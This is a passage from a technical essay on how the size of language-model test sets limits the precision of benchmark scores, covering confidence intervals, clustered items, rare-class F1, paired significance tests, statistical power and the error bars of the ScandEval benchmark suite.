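The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates it with the results. For *k* right answers out of *n*, this gives a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95 percent. If the model gets all 20 items right, the standard formula gives 100 percent with no margin of error. The Bayesian interval runs from 83.9 to 99.9 percent and the Wilson interval from 83.9 to 100 percent.

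Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a test size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the accuracy and how the items relate to one another. They argue that evaluators should use the better intervals everywhere, because they are no harder to calculate. For example, *evalci* computes Wilson intervals from a table of item results. At EuroEval's standard test size, the choice hardly matters. For an accuracy of 70 percent on 2,048 items, the centre of the Wilson interval is only 0.04 points below the score. It does matter for agent benchmarks, and for the smallest language datasets when a model gets nearly everything right.

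### Items that come in groups

A larger error arises when items are not independent. In reading comprehension, several questions often refer to one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlation between items from the same group to the usual variance. He calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, whose 9,622 questions refer to only 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the usual formula. The clustered error was 1.88 times the usual one on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H.

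Since precision grows with the square root of the number of items, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions are worth about 1,030 independent ones. If every group has *m* items and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. In the second case, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the formula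 ten variants of each template multiply the standard error by 2.8, and the 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Increasing the number of variants per template from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

Other groups matter much less. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but for a typical agent the correlation within a project is below 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from just two projects instead of all 12 raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

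How much a cap reduces precision depends on whether it samples individual questions or whole groups. Suppose a suite caps DROP at 1,000 questions. If it draws them individually, they come from most of the 588 passages, and Miller's figures imply a standard error of about 1.9 points (assuming equally many questions per passage). If it draws whole passages until it has 1,000 questions, it gets about 61 passages and a standard error of about 4.2 points. In the first case, removing 90 percent of the questions raises the standard error by less than half, because most of those questions added little precision.

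Groups matter for generalized accuracy, but they don't affect how well individually drawn items estimate the full original score, which is why the correction fitted MMLU so well even though its questions belong to 57 subjects. When Lin and colleagues treated those subjects as a sample from a wider range of possible subjects, the margins for the full benchmark rose from 0.7–0.8 points to 3.3–5.3 points. The larger margins come from a deliberately cautious statistical model, but they show how little we can learn about other subjects from 14,042 questions on these 57.

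Clustered standard errors need many groups to work. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they too were unreliable on small test sets, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the grouping contained the true value as often as they should.

### Scores that depend on a rare class

With F1, the number of test items can be a misleading guide to precision. For a single class, F1 depends on the true positives (TP, items the model correctly assigned to the class), the false positives (FP, items it wrongly assigned to it) and the false negatives (FN, items of the class that it missed). Bowyer and colleagues derive an approximate standard error:

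standard error of F1 = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)/(2TP + FP + FN))

The F1 score for a class does not count the items that the model correctly left out of that class. Suppose 100 of the 2,048 restaurant reviews are neutral. The model finds 70 of them, misses 30 and wrongly labels 30 others as neutral, which gives an F1 score of 0.70 with a margin of 7.2 points. For the same answers, the model's accuracy at deciding whether each review is neutral would be 97.1 percent with a margin of 0.7 points, a tenth as large.

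Macro-F1, a common measure when classes are uneven in size, is the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes. With three classes, the neutral reviews determine a third of the score although they make up 5 percent of the items. Their noise alone contributes about 2.4 points to the margin. A validation split of 256 items would have 12 or 13 neutral reviews. The formula then gives a margin of about 20 points for their F1 score, but the formula is unreliable for so few items.

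A suite can therefore often remove items from a common class without adding much noise to the score, as long as it keeps the rare ones. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shrinks a money-laundering detection benchmark this way. It keeps every suspicious transaction and samples only the ordinary ones, weighting each sampled one by the number it represents. In one version, 2,139 transactions represent about a million. The tested system's F1 score was identical to its full score at all 12 subset sizes, because the system raised no false alarms on the sampled transactions. If a system did raise false alarms, a single one in the sample could count as hundreds, and the score would become noisy.

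### A benchmark with 31 to 48 items per language

SemEval-2020 Task 1 is a benchmark with very small test sets, with only 37 English, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish words. Systems have to decide whether each word changed its meaning between two historical periods, and 33 teams submitted 186 systems to the original competition. The test sets are small because human annotators had to compare many old and new uses of every word to label it.

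Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, calculated how these sizes affect the scores. A single word changes the accuracy by 2.1 points in German and 3.2 in Swedish. At an accuracy of 50 percent, the margin of error ranges from 14.1 to 17.6 points. An English system with 20 correct words scores 54 percent and one with 24 scores 65 percent, so four words account for the 11-point gap. The Wilson interval for the weaker system runs from 38 to 69 percent, so its true accuracy could well be higher than the other system's score.

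In the second part of the task, systems rank the words by how much they changed and are scored by rank correlation with the human ranking. These scores are no more precise than those from the first part. For a correlation of 0.5 on the 37 English words, Phan-Tat and colleagues give an approximate 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 0.71, which is consistent with either a weak or a strong system.

They present these figures as illustrations, not exact tests. Caution is justified because the organisers searched historical dictionaries for words that had probably changed and added comparable words that had not, rather than drawing words at random. The margins therefore describe performance on other words chosen in the same way, not on the whole vocabulary.

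A wrong label also distorts a score more when the test set is small. The benchmark lists the German noun *Seminar* as unchanged, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to a course. If they are right, a system that detects the change loses 2.1 points, about as much as the margin of error on a test set of 2,048 items.

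## How large must a test set be to tell two models apart?

With 2,048 test items and accuracies near 70 percent, the true gap between two models usually has to be two to three percentage points for a paired comparison to detect it reliably. With 256 items, it has to be five to eight points. The required gap depends mainly on how often the two models disagree, and it is larger if the evaluator has only their overall scores.

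### Comparing two separate scores

Suppose model A scores 71 percent on 2,048 items and model B scores 69 percent. Both scores contain noise, and bad luck for B widens A's lead just as much as good luck for A does. The variances of the two scores therefore add up, even though the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

unpaired standard error of the gap = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

Each model's score has a standard error of about 1.0 points, so the gap between the scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if two equally good models would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. The gap here would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, so A's two-point lead is not statistically significant.

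The same calculation applies to published error bars. If two scores each have a margin of 7 points, the gap between them must exceed √2 × 7, or about 10 points, to tell the models apart. Wang applies this to the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which gives margins of around 7 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Many of the gaps in that report are smaller than 10 points.

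An unpaired comparison is the only option if the evaluators publish just overall scores or if each drew a separate random subsample.

### Comparing the models item by item

When both models answer the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. To use this, the evaluator gives each item a value of 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the gap, *g*. Their squares equal 1 on the items where exactly one model is right, and *d* is the share of such items. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, so

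paired standard error of the gap = √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*) ≈ √(*d*/*n*)

For a gap of two points, *g*² is 0.0004, so leaving it out makes almost no difference. If the models disagree in this sense on 10 percent of the 2,048 items, the standard error is 0.7 points. Any gap above 1.4 points is then significant, so A's two-point lead is now significant.

Using the unpaired formula is equivalent to assuming that the two models' errors are independent. Two such models with 70 percent accuracy would disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of items, and putting *d* = 0.42 into the paired formula gives the unpaired standard error of 1.4 points. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the models fail on the same items more often.

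For answers scored right or wrong, the standard paired test is McNemar's test. It uses only *b*, the number of items that A alone gets right, and *c*, the number that B alone gets right. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The difference *b* − *c* would then have a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*), so the evaluator calculates

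*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

and treats the gap as significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose A alone is right on 120 of the 2,048 items and B alone on 85. Then *z* is 35/14.3, or 2.4, and A's lead of 1.7 points is significant.

This version approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve. An exact version uses the probabilities themselves, and *evalci* switches to it when the models disagree on fewer than 25 items. The two versions can disagree even on a large test set. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two open models on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Only the first model was right on 295 items, and only the second was right on 249. Equally good models would produce a gap at least this large 4.9 percent of the time by the approximate test and 5.4 percent by the exact one, so the gap is significant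 at the 5 percent level only by the approximate test.

McNemar's test does not work for F1, because F1 is not an average over items. For such measures, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends a randomisation test. The evaluator swaps the two models' predictions on each item with a probability of one half, then recalculates the gap between their scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

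### The smallest gap a test set can detect

A test set will often miss a true gap that is only just large enough to be significant. If A's true lead is exactly 1.4 points, bad luck pushes the measured lead below 1.4 about half the time. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the true gap has a certain size, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To reach that, the true gap has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed result has an 80 percent chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

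(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*)

The table gives both figures, in points, for models with about 70 percent accuracy.

| Share of items on which exactly one model is right | 2,048 items: significant | 2,048 items: detected 80% of the time | 256 items: significant | 256 items: detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
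| 0.21 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 (same as unpaired) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 11.3 |

The figures for 256 items in the first row are too optimistic. The models would disagree on only about eight items, and the difference would be significant by the exact test only if all eight favoured the same model, which is a gap of 3.1 points.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of items needed to detect a gap *g* 80 percent of the time:

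*n* = 7.85 × *d*/*g*²

With *d* = 0.10, detecting a one-point gap takes about 7,850 items. Jentoft's original test split of 10,487 items was large enough for that, while the resized split can reliably detect only gaps of two points or more.

Miller calculates that 969 items are enough to detect a three-point gap, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. His example assumes the models' answers contain no prediction noise. If two models disagree on 21 percent of items, which is common when each gives a single answer per item, detecting the same gap takes about 1,830 items.

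### How often do two models disagree?

Wang measured the paired variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that it was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance for one model with accuracy *p*. At 70 percent accuracy that is 0.21, so a typical pair disagrees on about 21 percent of items, about twice the 10 percent assumed above. At that rate, pairing halves the variance, which has the same effect as doubling the number of test items. On 2,048 items, it lowers the minimum detectable difference from 4.0 points to 2.8, compared with 2.0 under the 10 percent assumption.

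Wang explains this by assuming that both models have the same probability *u* of answering a given item correctly, and that they answer independently. Exactly one of them is then right with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). He found that the data are fitted well by a Beta distribution of *u* with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, which is U-shaped, with most items either very easy or very hard. Averaging 2*u*(1 − *u*) over that distribution gives exactly *p*(1 − *p*). In this simplified picture, the models disagree only because their answers vary from run to run, and two runs of the same model would disagree just as often.

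If so, averaging several answers per item should make a paired comparison much more sensitive. In Wang's HumanEval example, for models with 50 percent accuracy on the 164 problems, an observed gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one with averaged answers. For a true gap to be detected 80 percent of the time, it would have to be roughly 15, 11, and 3 to 6 points, respectively.

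Kotawala's results support Wang's rule of thumb, which implies that pairing halves the number of items needed. In 40 comparisons among five small open models, pairing reduced that number by a median factor of 2.15, though the factor ranged from 1.3 to 5.4. The range may be this wide because some pairs of models disagree on many more items than others. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 items, Kotawala found that Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, neighbours on the leaderboard, disagreed on 26 percent of the items, while calme-3.2 and calme-3.1, two versions of one model, disagreed on 3 percent. A developer testing a small change to a model can therefore detect much smaller gaps than someone choosing between unrelated models. Wang also notes that pairing gains little when models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, because their errors are then almost unrelated.

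Evaluators can estimate *d* from the validation split before they use the test split. Across pairs of 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how often two models agreed on the validation data and how often they agreed on the test data. Even a validation split of 256 items gives a rough estimate. If two models disagree on 10 percent of those items, the true share is probably between 6 and 14 percent.

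Groups of related items can make a comparison less certain, just as they do for a single score. The fourth and fifth models in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro ranking were 6.6 points apart, a gap that could be detected with about 430 independent items. But much of the lead came from particular subjects. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the number of items needed rose to about 13,600, more than the benchmark has. The fourth model clearly leads on questions from these 14 subjects, but its lead might not hold for others.

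### An early warning from GLUE

Card and colleagues examined whether test sets were large enough to detect the improvements that researchers were reporting. They studied GLUE, a popular collection of English language-understanding tasks, and found 57 claims of a new best accuracy in 14 papers. Most of the papers reported no significance test. To estimate *d*, they used ten strong models' predictions to fit a formula for how often two models agree, given their accuracies. They then calculated the minimum detectable difference against the best model of May 2020.

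| Dataset | Test items | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (not part of GLUE) | 8,862 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical improvement was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 percent of the 57 claims came from comparisons with at least 80 percent power. They suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

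SST-2, a sentiment dataset, is nearly as large as a standard EuroEval test set, yet its minimum detectable difference is only 1.0 points. The best model already classified 97 percent of the items correctly, so a new model would disagree with it on only an estimated 2 or 3 percent. As models approach a perfect score, a test set can detect smaller gaps, but there is also less room for improvement.

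A test with low power also exaggerates the gaps it finds. Card and colleagues give the example of a new model that is truly two points better than the old one. The new model alone is right on 6 percent of items, and the old model alone on 4 percent. With 500 test items, a gap has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant gap is larger than the true one. The power is about 25 percent, and significant results overstate the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80 percent and the factor falls to 1.1.

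On a validation split of 256 items, the same two-point gap would be significant only about 17 percent of the time, and those significant results would show a gap of nearly five points on average. If researchers publish only their significant results, many of the large improvements they report will shrink on new data. With 500 items, the same rate of disagreement and a true gap of half a point, about one significant result in six would favour the worse model.

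### How common are error bars and power calculations?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In July 2026, *evalci* still described the dominant practice as reporting a single accuracy number per model, without testing the differences between models.

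Some recent papers have started to address error bars and statistical power. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy and security advice, includes a checklist on which authors state whether they report error bars and how they calculated them. *Music I Care About* (2026), a test of how well models perceive music, reports the minimum detectable difference for several benchmark sizes and finds that 300 items are enough to detect a gap of six points. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes that evaluators who compare a model with a compressed version of itself fix the number of items and the expected rate of disagreement before seeing any results, so that they know in advance what the test can detect.

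Published error bars can be too narrow. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. Using a language model to grade answers adds another source of error, because different graders disagree. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items does not reduce this error.

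Several reanalyses have checked whether published gaps between models are larger than the noise. *The Verification Tax* (2026) compared the published scores of well-known models from GPT-4 to Llama 3 405B. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, none of the three pairs it examined were statistically distinguishable. Kotawala used a stricter standard, which required 80 percent power to detect a gap of the observed size. Of the 40 comparisons among small open models, 11 fell short, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. Every comparison with a gap above five points met the standard.

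A leaderboard also involves many comparisons at once. Among 100 equally good models, about 250 of the 4,950 pairs would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For Kotawala's 40 comparisons, this roughly doubles the number of items needed. *evalci* applied a slightly less strict correction to the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Only overall scores were available, so the comparison was unpaired. A paired comparison might have found more of the gaps significant.

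### What averaging over many datasets can repair

A suite can rank models much more reliably on their average score than on any single dataset, because averaging over datasets reduces noise much as adding items does. If the errors are independent across *k* datasets and the gap has the same standard error on each, the standard error of the average gap is √*k* times smaller. For the 14 datasets of the first ScandEval, with 2,048 items in each and two models that disagree on 10 percent of them, the minimum detectable difference falls from 2.0 points on one dataset to 0.5 for the average.

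The gain is smaller if the datasets overlap, for instance if several contain translations of the same questions. Adding a very small dataset can even make the average less reliable than the larger dataset alone. Wang warns that this probably happens when MMLU is averaged with the much smaller HumanEval. Suppose two models disagree on 20 percent of the items in each of two sets, one with 10,000 items and one with 100. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.4 points on the large set and 4.5 on the small one. The plain average of the two gaps has a standard error of 2.2 points, five times that of the large set alone.

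A precise average also does not show which model is better at language tasks in general. If A's lead over B varies between datasets with a standard deviation of three points, the average lead over 14 datasets estimates the lead on similar datasets outside the suite with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Adding more datasets would reduce that margin, but enlarging the test sets would not.

Someone choosing a model for Danish sentiment analysis still depends mostly on the Danish sentiment dataset, whatever the average is. Wang recommends looking at the individual *z* values before combining them. To combine them with equal weight, the evaluator adds them and divides the sum by √*k* for *k* datasets. If A leads with *z* = 1 on each of 14 datasets, no single lead is significant, but the combined value is 3.7, strong evidence that A is better overall. If A leads with *z* = 4 in Danish and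 trails with *z* = −4 in Faroese, the combined value is zero, although the two models clearly differ in both languages.

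## Do repeated runs and bootstrapping make up for a small test set?

Repeated runs and bootstrapping do not make up for a small test set. Running a model ten times averages out random variation between training runs or prompts, but every run uses the same test items, and bootstrapping only resamples those items. ScandEval combines the two methods, and its error bars probably leave out most of the noise from having only 2,048 test items.

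### The bootstrap on ten items

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary from one test set to another when the evaluator has only one. It uses that test set to represent all similar questions and draws new test sets from it. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets numbers 4, 7 and 9 wrong, and scores 70 percent.

1. The evaluator draws ten item numbers at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The result might be 3, 7, 7, 1, 10, 4, 9, 2, 7, 5.
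2. They score this list as if it were a test set. Item 7 counts three times, and items 6 and 8 do not count at all. The model is right on five of the ten, or 50 percent.
3. They repeat this thousands of times. The next draw might be 6, 6, 1, 8, 4, 2, 10, 3, 5, 8, for a score of 90 percent.
4. The standard deviation of all these scores is the bootstrap standard error, and the range containing the middle 95 percent of them is a 95 percent interval.

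The evaluator only recounts stored results, so the model does not have to answer anything again. In this example the standard error is 14.5 points, the same as the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives, because every draw has a 70 percent chance of landing on an item the model got right. The bootstrap therefore adds nothing to the formula for plain accuracy. It is useful for measures whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, ScandEval's main measure for sentiment, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses.

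The bootstrap also fails on very small test sets, much as the formula does. The interval here runs from 40 to 100 percent, but a model that failed three items cannot have a true accuracy of 100 percent. A perfect score would again give an interval of zero width.

When a model scores 70 percent on a ten-item test, its bootstrap scores centre on 70 percent no matter how many times the evaluator resamples those items. If the model's true accuracy is 60 percent and the items happened to be easy, resampling will not correct the overestimate.

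### ScandEval's ten rounds

For each model and dataset, Nielsen sets a new random seed, fine-tunes the model on the training split, and scores it on a bootstrapped version of the test split. He does this ten times. The seed determines, among other things, the starting values of the layer that fine-tuning adds to the model. For prompted models, Nielsen and colleagues draw a new random set of solved examples for the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The reported score is the mean of the ten scores, with a 95 percent interval.

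The preprint of the 2023 paper gives that interval as

mean ± 1.96/(*N* − 1) × (sum of the *N* scores)

This cannot be right. For ten scores averaging 70 percent, the margin would be 152 points, and it would grow as the model improved. The *N* − 1 suggests that Nielsen meant to use the standard deviation of the ten scores, *s*, whose usual formula divides by *N* − 1. There are then two plausible intervals:

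- mean ± 1.96 × *s*, which describes how far a single round may be from the average round
- mean ± 1.96 × *s*/√10, which describes how precisely ten rounds determine that average

ScandEval's release notes from November 2021 suggest the second. They list the aggregated output as "means and standard errors", and the standard error of a mean of ten scores is normally *s*/√10.

An earlier version of ScandEval calculated a margin for the number of test items and added it to the interval from the repeated fine-tuning. According to *A Scandinavian Natural Language Understanding Benchmark*, an early page on ScandEval's website, a later version scored each of ten fine-tuned models on the test set and nine bootstrapped copies of it, then averaged all 100 scores. The maintainers then switched to one bootstrapped test set per fine-tuned model, so that every benchmarked model would have exactly ten scores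 and the intervals would be easier to compare. Users can change the number of rounds, but ScandEval then keeps their results off its leaderboards.

### What the interval measures

Nielsen writes that varying the seeds and bootstrapping the test set together capture training noise and test-set noise. The ten scores do contain both kinds of noise, and dividing by √10 shrinks both, but averaging ten rounds actually reduces only the training noise.

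The score in one round is the sum of four parts:

score = true accuracy + item effect + redraw effect + training effect

The item effect is the data noise, which is the same in all ten rounds. The redraw effect comes from bootstrapping and changes every round. So does the training effect, which for a prompted model is the effect of the examples in the prompt. Writing *V* for variance, the mean of ten rounds differs from the true accuracy with a variance of

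*V*(items) + [*V*(redraw) + *V*(training)]/10

The item effect moves all ten scores up or down together, so it does not affect the spread between them. The squared spread, *s*², therefore estimates *V*(redraw) + *V*(training), and *s*²/10 covers only the second term of the formula. It omits the first term, the uncertainty from having a small test set.

Suppose the model is 70 percent accurate and gives the same answers in every round, so there is no training noise. Redrawing imitates the original choice of items, so *V*(redraw) and *V*(items) are both about 0.7 × 0.3/2,048, which is a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The interval with √10 has a margin of 1.96 × 1.0/√10, or 0.6 points, while the correct margin is 2.1 points. An interval of ±0.6 points would contain the true accuracy less than half the time, instead of 95 percent of the time.

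This is like a pollster interviewing 2,048 people, drawing ten random samples from the completed forms, and treating them as ten separate polls. With 1,000 samples, the calculated margin of error would fall to 0.06 points even though the pollster had interviewed no one else.

The table adds training noise, measured as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across training runs. All figures are in percentage points, and the accuracy is again 70 percent.

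| Training noise | ScandEval's margin, if it divides by √10 | Correct margin for ScandEval's mean | Correct margin for ten runs on the full test set | Correct margin for one run on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 6.2 |

The last two columns show why the ten runs are useful. If training noise is 3 points, a single run has a margin of 6.2 points, but an evaluator who trained the model only once could not know that. Ten runs cut the margin by more than half. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *Beyond statistical significance*, likewise find that evaluators substantially underestimate the uncertainty unless they count variation from both the model and the data.

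Bootstrapping the test set in each round, by contrast, makes the mean slightly less precise. A redraw of 2,048 items contains only about 1,295 distinct items, and the rest are not scored in that round. Scoring the full test set every time would remove this effect and leave a variance of *V*(items) + *V*(training)/10.

Readers can repair a published margin themselves if the score is an accuracy and the suite did divide by √10. The reported margin covers exactly the term that shrinks with repetition, so it only needs the item margin added in squares:

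corrected margin = √(item margin² + reported margin²)

For a reported margin of 0.9 points and an item margin of 2.0 points, the corrected margin is 2.2 points. For F1 or the Matthews coefficient, the item margin has to be computed by bootstrapping the model's stored answers.

### A better interval from the same ten runs

A more direct method is to score the full test set in every run, then bootstrap the items, keeping all the runs of each item together. If the evaluator draws item 7 twice, all its results count twice. The job-search company Indeed (2026) tested this method in simulations with 200 items, five runs per item and a true accuracy of 70 percent. The 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy in 95.2 percent of 2,000 trials.

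Other ways of combining runs with the bootstrap did worse. Picking one of the five runs at random for each drawn item gave an interval more than twice as wide, which contained the true accuracy every time. That interval had the spread of a single run, although the score averaged five runs. ScandEval's interval without the √10 would have the same fault, and in the table it would be as wide as the margin for one run. Taking the model's most common answer to each item did worst. Its intervals never contained the true accuracy, because a majority vote of five answers is more accurate than one answer.

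Indeed's method assumes that an item's results across runs are independent of the results on other items. This is reasonable when a provider's system returns slightly different answers each time, but not for ScandEval, where one bad fine-tuning run or one unhelpful set of examples can lower the score on hundreds of items. Bootstrapping the items does not capture this shared effect, so the evaluator has to add the variance of the ten full-test scores, divided by ten, to the bootstrap variance.

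Suppose the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.93 points and the ten full-test scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.93² + 1.5²/10), or 2.0 points. This formula counts a little of the prediction noise twice, which makes the interval slightly too wide.

### The mean rank score

The leaderboards in the 2024 paper rank models by mean rank score, which combines average score and average rank. Nielsen and colleagues objected to using a plain average of scores because the measures for different tasks have different ranges, so some tasks would get more weight than others. Average rank alone would count a tiny gap between models the same as a large one.

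On each dataset, the best model gets a rank score of 1. The program then goes down the list and tests whether the next model is significantly worse. If not, that model gets the same rank score. If so, the program raises the rank score by the gap between the two means, divided by the standard deviation of all the models' means on that dataset. With means of 72, 71.5 and 70 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, the rank scores might be 1, 1 and 1.4. A model's final score is its average rank score over the datasets, and lower is better.

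The significance test is Welch's *t*-test, which compares two groups of independent measurements without assuming that they vary equally. Here each group is a model's ten scores:

*t* = (mean(A) − mean(B))/√(*s*(A)²/10 + *s*(B)²/10)

The ten scores are independent evidence about how a model does on these 2,048 items with different seeds or prompts, but not about how it would do on other items, because they all share the same item effect. For two models with 70 percent accuracy and no training noise, treating the scores as independent gives a denominator of 0.45 points in the significance test, so any gap above 0.8 points is significant. A correct paired comparison requires a gap of 1.4 points if the models disagree on 10 percent of items, and 2.0 points if they disagree on 21 percent.

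Two equally good models would differ by at least 0.8 points about 28 percent of the time in the first case and 46 percent in the second. Even with independent scores, the error rate would be 10 percent instead of the intended 5, because the test is one-tailed. It checks for a gap in only one direction, but the program sorts the models first and always tests the direction of the observed gap.

A false result has a limited effect on the rank score, because the score grows with the size of the gap. On a dataset where models typically differ by 10 points, a spurious one-point gap adds 0.1 to the rank score and 0.025 to the average over four datasets. But gaps on the leaderboard can be even smaller than that. In the 2024 paper, the top two models for Danish, both versions of GPT-4, had scores of 1.24 and 1.25. The tests used in the mean rank score are too lenient to show whether the order of such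 a pair would hold on new items.

Welch's test also does not account for pairing. ScandEval fixes its seeds, so all models probably get the same ten redraws, and an easy redraw raises every model's score in that round. Pairing the scores by round would remove this shared variation from the comparison but would still not account for the item effect. To account for it, the evaluator has to pair the models' results item by item, using each model's average on each item over the ten runs.

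A simulation by the blogger cstorm125 (2026), in *Benchmaxxing Series*, shows how much this can help. It simulates eight runs of each of three models on 4,000 questions: an original, an exact copy of it, and a version that is truly one point better. The table shows how often each method reported a significant difference in 2,000 trials.

| Method | Better version | Exact copy (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
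| McNemar's test on one run | 38.5% | 4.9% |
| Paired *t*-test on each question's average over eight runs | 99.5% | 4.8% |
| Bootstrap of the questions, separately for each model | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Bootstrap of the runs, with the spread divided by √30 | 100.0% | 40.2% |

The last method creates 30 artificial runs by randomly picking one of the eight real answers to each question, then treats them as 30 real runs. It resamples runs, while ScandEval resamples items, but both treat the resampled data as new evidence. The paired *t*-test does so well partly because the better version behaves exactly like the original on 99 percent of the questions, which wouldn't happen with two unrelated models.

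### More runs or more items?

Whether an evaluator should spend money on runs or items depends on where the noise comes from.

| Source of noise | Do more runs reduce it? | Do more test items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which items are in the test set (data noise) | no | yes |
| Varying answers to the same item (prediction noise) | yes | yes |
| A seed or set of prompt examples that shifts the whole score | yes | no |
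| Which 1,024 items a model is fine-tuned on | no | no |

An early version of ScandEval bootstrapped the training data as well, but the suite now fine-tunes on the same training split in all ten rounds, so its interval cannot reflect how much the score would change with a different 1,024 training items (last row). Prompted models avoid part of this problem because each round draws new examples from the split.

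For data noise and prediction noise, Indeed gives a formula for how much repetition helps. With *k* runs per item, the margin shrinks to

√((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*)

of its single-run width, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. If ρ is one half, ten runs reduce a margin of 2.0 points to 1.5. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to 1.4, because the factor never falls below √ρ.

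In practice ρ varies widely. Indeed ran five open models five times on the mathematics and biology questions of MMLU-Pro, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and measured the gap between the two prompts. On mathematics, five runs narrowed the interval by only 3 percent for Gemma 3 12B, where ρ was 0.89, but by 54 percent for Qwen 3 8B, where ρ was 0.02. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs, which are enough for a rough estimate of ρ, before doing more.

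Jentoft's original test split is large enough to allow a choice between more runs and more items. Ten runs on 2,048 items produce 20,480 answers, and so do two runs on 10,240 items. At 70 percent accuracy, with ρ at one half and no shared effect from seeds or prompts, the margin is 1.5 points for the ten runs and 0.8 for the two runs. If seeds or prompts shift the whole score by a standard deviation of one point, both designs have a margin of 1.6 points. With a larger standard deviation, ten runs on the small test set are more precise. For a fine-tuned model, the design with the larger test set also needs only two rounds of training instead of ten, but two scores are too few to show how large the training noise is.

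## Do smaller test sets keep the ranking of models?

Smaller test sets usually keep the order of models that differ clearly in strength, but they often misorder models with similar scores. About 250 randomly drawn items are enough to rank two models correctly most of the time if their accuracies differ by two points or more. With ten items, the gap has to be at least 3 to 6.5 points, depending on the benchmark, even with a good method for choosing the items.

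### HELM with a fraction of its items

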